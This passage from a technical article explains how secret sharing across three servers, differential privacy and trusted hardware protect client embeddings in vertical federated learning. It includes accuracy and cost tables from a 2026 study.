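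The servers can add two hidden numbers without communicating, by adding the corresponding shares. Multiplication requires communication. If x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, then xy is the sum of nine products. A server with shares 1 and 2 of both numbers can compute x₁y₁, x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and the other two servers can compute the remaining six products between them. Each server then masks its result and sends it to another server, so that every server again holds two shares of the answer. A neural network needs many multiplications, so these exchanges add a lot of communication.

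Secret sharing doesn't require anyone to keep a decryption key, as homomorphic encryption does, but it depends on the servers not pooling their shares, so it matters who runs them. If the hospital ran one of the three servers, the other two operators would have to collude to read its embeddings.

### Training and releasing a model with three servers

Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, combine secret sharing with differential privacy. They assume that at most one of the three servers is corrupt, and that even this server follows the protocol. Their basic method keeps the encoders frozen:

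1. Each client computes its embeddings once and sends shares of them to the three servers. The client with the labels shares those too. The clients then have nothing more to send.
2. For each batch of 128 records, the servers compute the predictions and the gradients on shares. They clip each record's gradient to a maximum length of 1.2 and add the gradients up.
3. They add noise to the total, still on shares, and update the model.
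4. After training, they combine their shares of the finished model and publish it.

No server may know the noise, because it could then subtract it from the published model. Jin and colleagues have the servers jointly generate the noise by computing on shares. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), which deals with ordinary federated learning, describes a simpler method. Each of three servers draws its own noise with half the required variance, so if one subtracts its contribution, the other two still provide the full amount. The total variance is therefore 50% higher than required.

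At the start of every epoch, the servers shuffle the shared records without any of them learning the new order. The random selection of batches can therefore also count towards privacy, which it can't when the parties know who is in each batch. However, the privacy calculation treats each batch as a fresh random sample, while a shuffle puts every record into exactly one batch per epoch, so the true epsilon may be somewhat higher than the stated one.

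A second version keeps the records in a fixed order and adds correlated noise. The noise in later steps partly cancels the noise from earlier ones, so the final weights contain less noise.

### Accuracy by epsilon

Jin and colleagues tested two clients that each held part of every image. The server's model was a single layer, and the encoders were ResNet-18 networks pretrained on public images from ImageNet or CIFAR-100. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters. The table shows test accuracy after 20 epochs with a delta of 0.00001. For correlated noise, the accuracy shown at each epsilon is the better result from two training settings.

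| Data and encoder | Noise | No protection | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet encoder | Shuffled | 90.0% | 69.4% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet encoder | Correlated | 90.0% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 encoder | Shuffled | 91.4% | 81.2% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 encoder | Correlated | 91.4% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| EMNIST, ImageNet encoder | Shuffled | 94.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 79.2% |
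| EMNIST, ImageNet encoder | Correlated | 94.1% | 73.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| EMNIST, CIFAR-100 encoder | Shuffled | 93.8% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, CIFAR-100 encoder | Correlated | 93.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

The protected models lose between 10 and 21 percentage points of accuracy, but the noise probably isn't the main cause. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and shuffling, accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely improves as epsilon rises from 1 to 10, and stays about ten points below that of the unprotected system. The unprotected system also trained its encoders, while the protected ones left them frozen. An unprotected run with frozen encoders would separate the two effects, but the published tables don't include one.

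The results are still far better than those from adding noise to each embedding. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet encoders and 100 epochs, local noise gave 10.3% accuracy at an epsilon of 1, where guessing gives 10%, and 28.2% at an epsilon of 10. Training on shares with shuffling gave 63.7% and 73.9% at the same epsilons. The servers add noise to a total over 128 records instead of to every embedding, so the noise has to hide only the small change that each record makes to the total.

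But the two kinds of guarantee protect against different people. Local noise protects the hospital's embeddings from everyone, even if all the servers collude. In the system of Jin and colleagues, the differential privacy applies to what the servers release, so two colluding servers could read the exact embeddings.

Jin and colleagues also tested, only for comparison, a version in which the parties know who is in each batch but the privacy calculation still treats the random selection as protection. It reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a stated epsilon of 4, the highest in that test. They warn that this version breaks the anonymity the calculation assumes. The same assumption may explain the accuracy of some of the better results in this field.

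Jin and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack on the CIFAR-10 models. Its AUC (0.5 is random guessing) was 0.68 against the unprotected model and at most 0.52 against the protected ones at an epsilon of 8. An epsilon of 8 is a very weak guarantee by itself, so the evidence of protection comes from the attack result. Freezing the encoders may explain part of the improvement, since a single trained layer can memorise much less of its training data than two full networks.

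### Running time and traffic

Jin and colleagues measured time and traffic for single batches, using one laptop thread and simulated local and wide-area networks. The local network had a bandwidth of 1 Gbps and a delay of 1 ms, and the wide-area network had 200 Mbps and 20 ms. The table gives their measurements for CIFAR-10 with ImageNet encoders, multiplied by 20 epochs of about 313 batches each. The number of batches follows from the difference they report between two versions' times per epoch.

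| Version | Seconds per batch, local network | Traffic per batch | 20 epochs, local network | 20 epochs, wide-area network | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 14.9 | 474 MB | 26 hours | 6 days | 3.0 TB |
| Correlated noise | 14.6 | 454 MB | 25 hours | 6 days | 2.8 TB |
| Correlated noise, encoders also trained | 132.8 | 6,221 MB | 10 days | 50 days | 39 TB |

These figures are for training one layer, which would take a few minutes at most on unprotected embeddings. They exclude the preparation phase, in which the servers generate random numbers for later use, which Jin and colleagues say takes significant time. But servers with many processor cores should be faster than one thread on a laptop. EMNIST has 26 classes instead of ten, and its batches took about twice as long when the encoders were frozen.

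Most of the traffic flows between the servers, so a hospital with a slow connection could still take part if its encoder stayed frozen. Smaller embeddings also reduce time and traffic. The CIFAR-100 encoders produce 512 numbers for each client instead of 1,000, which roughly halves both.

The third version in the table also adapts the encoders. The servers can't return an exact gradient for each embedding, because it would reveal too much, and noise added to each gradient separately would overwhelm it. So they release one noisy gradient for a whole batch. The client knows how each of its records affects that gradient, so it can estimate the individual gradients from a system of linear equations. This extra training usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and never by as much as three. Jin and colleagues attribute the small gains to the strong noise, which makes the estimates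 poor. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet encoders, the extra training took about nine times as long.

The protocol protects embeddings during training, but every later prediction needs new ones. The clients could secret-share those too and have the servers run the published model on the shares. If the clients instead sent the embeddings openly to the model's operator, the operator could use the reconstruction attacks that secret sharing prevented during training.

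### Trusted hardware

A server can also process embeddings inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hospital and the bank would check which program is running there, encrypt their embeddings for it, and let it train the model at close to ordinary speed. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes such a system, which Google uses to train models for its Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted data tied to a list of permitted programs, outsiders can inspect that list in public logs, and the programs release models with differential privacy. The system handles ordinary federated learning, but the same approach could protect embeddings. Clients must then trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the difficulty of a mathematical problem or a group of separate servers.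 Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* makes its guarantees "subject to the correctness of" hardware from AMD, Intel and others. A flaw in that hardware could expose every embedding in readable form. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* therefore combines trusted hardware with cryptographic aggregation to reduce how much users must trust any one safeguard.
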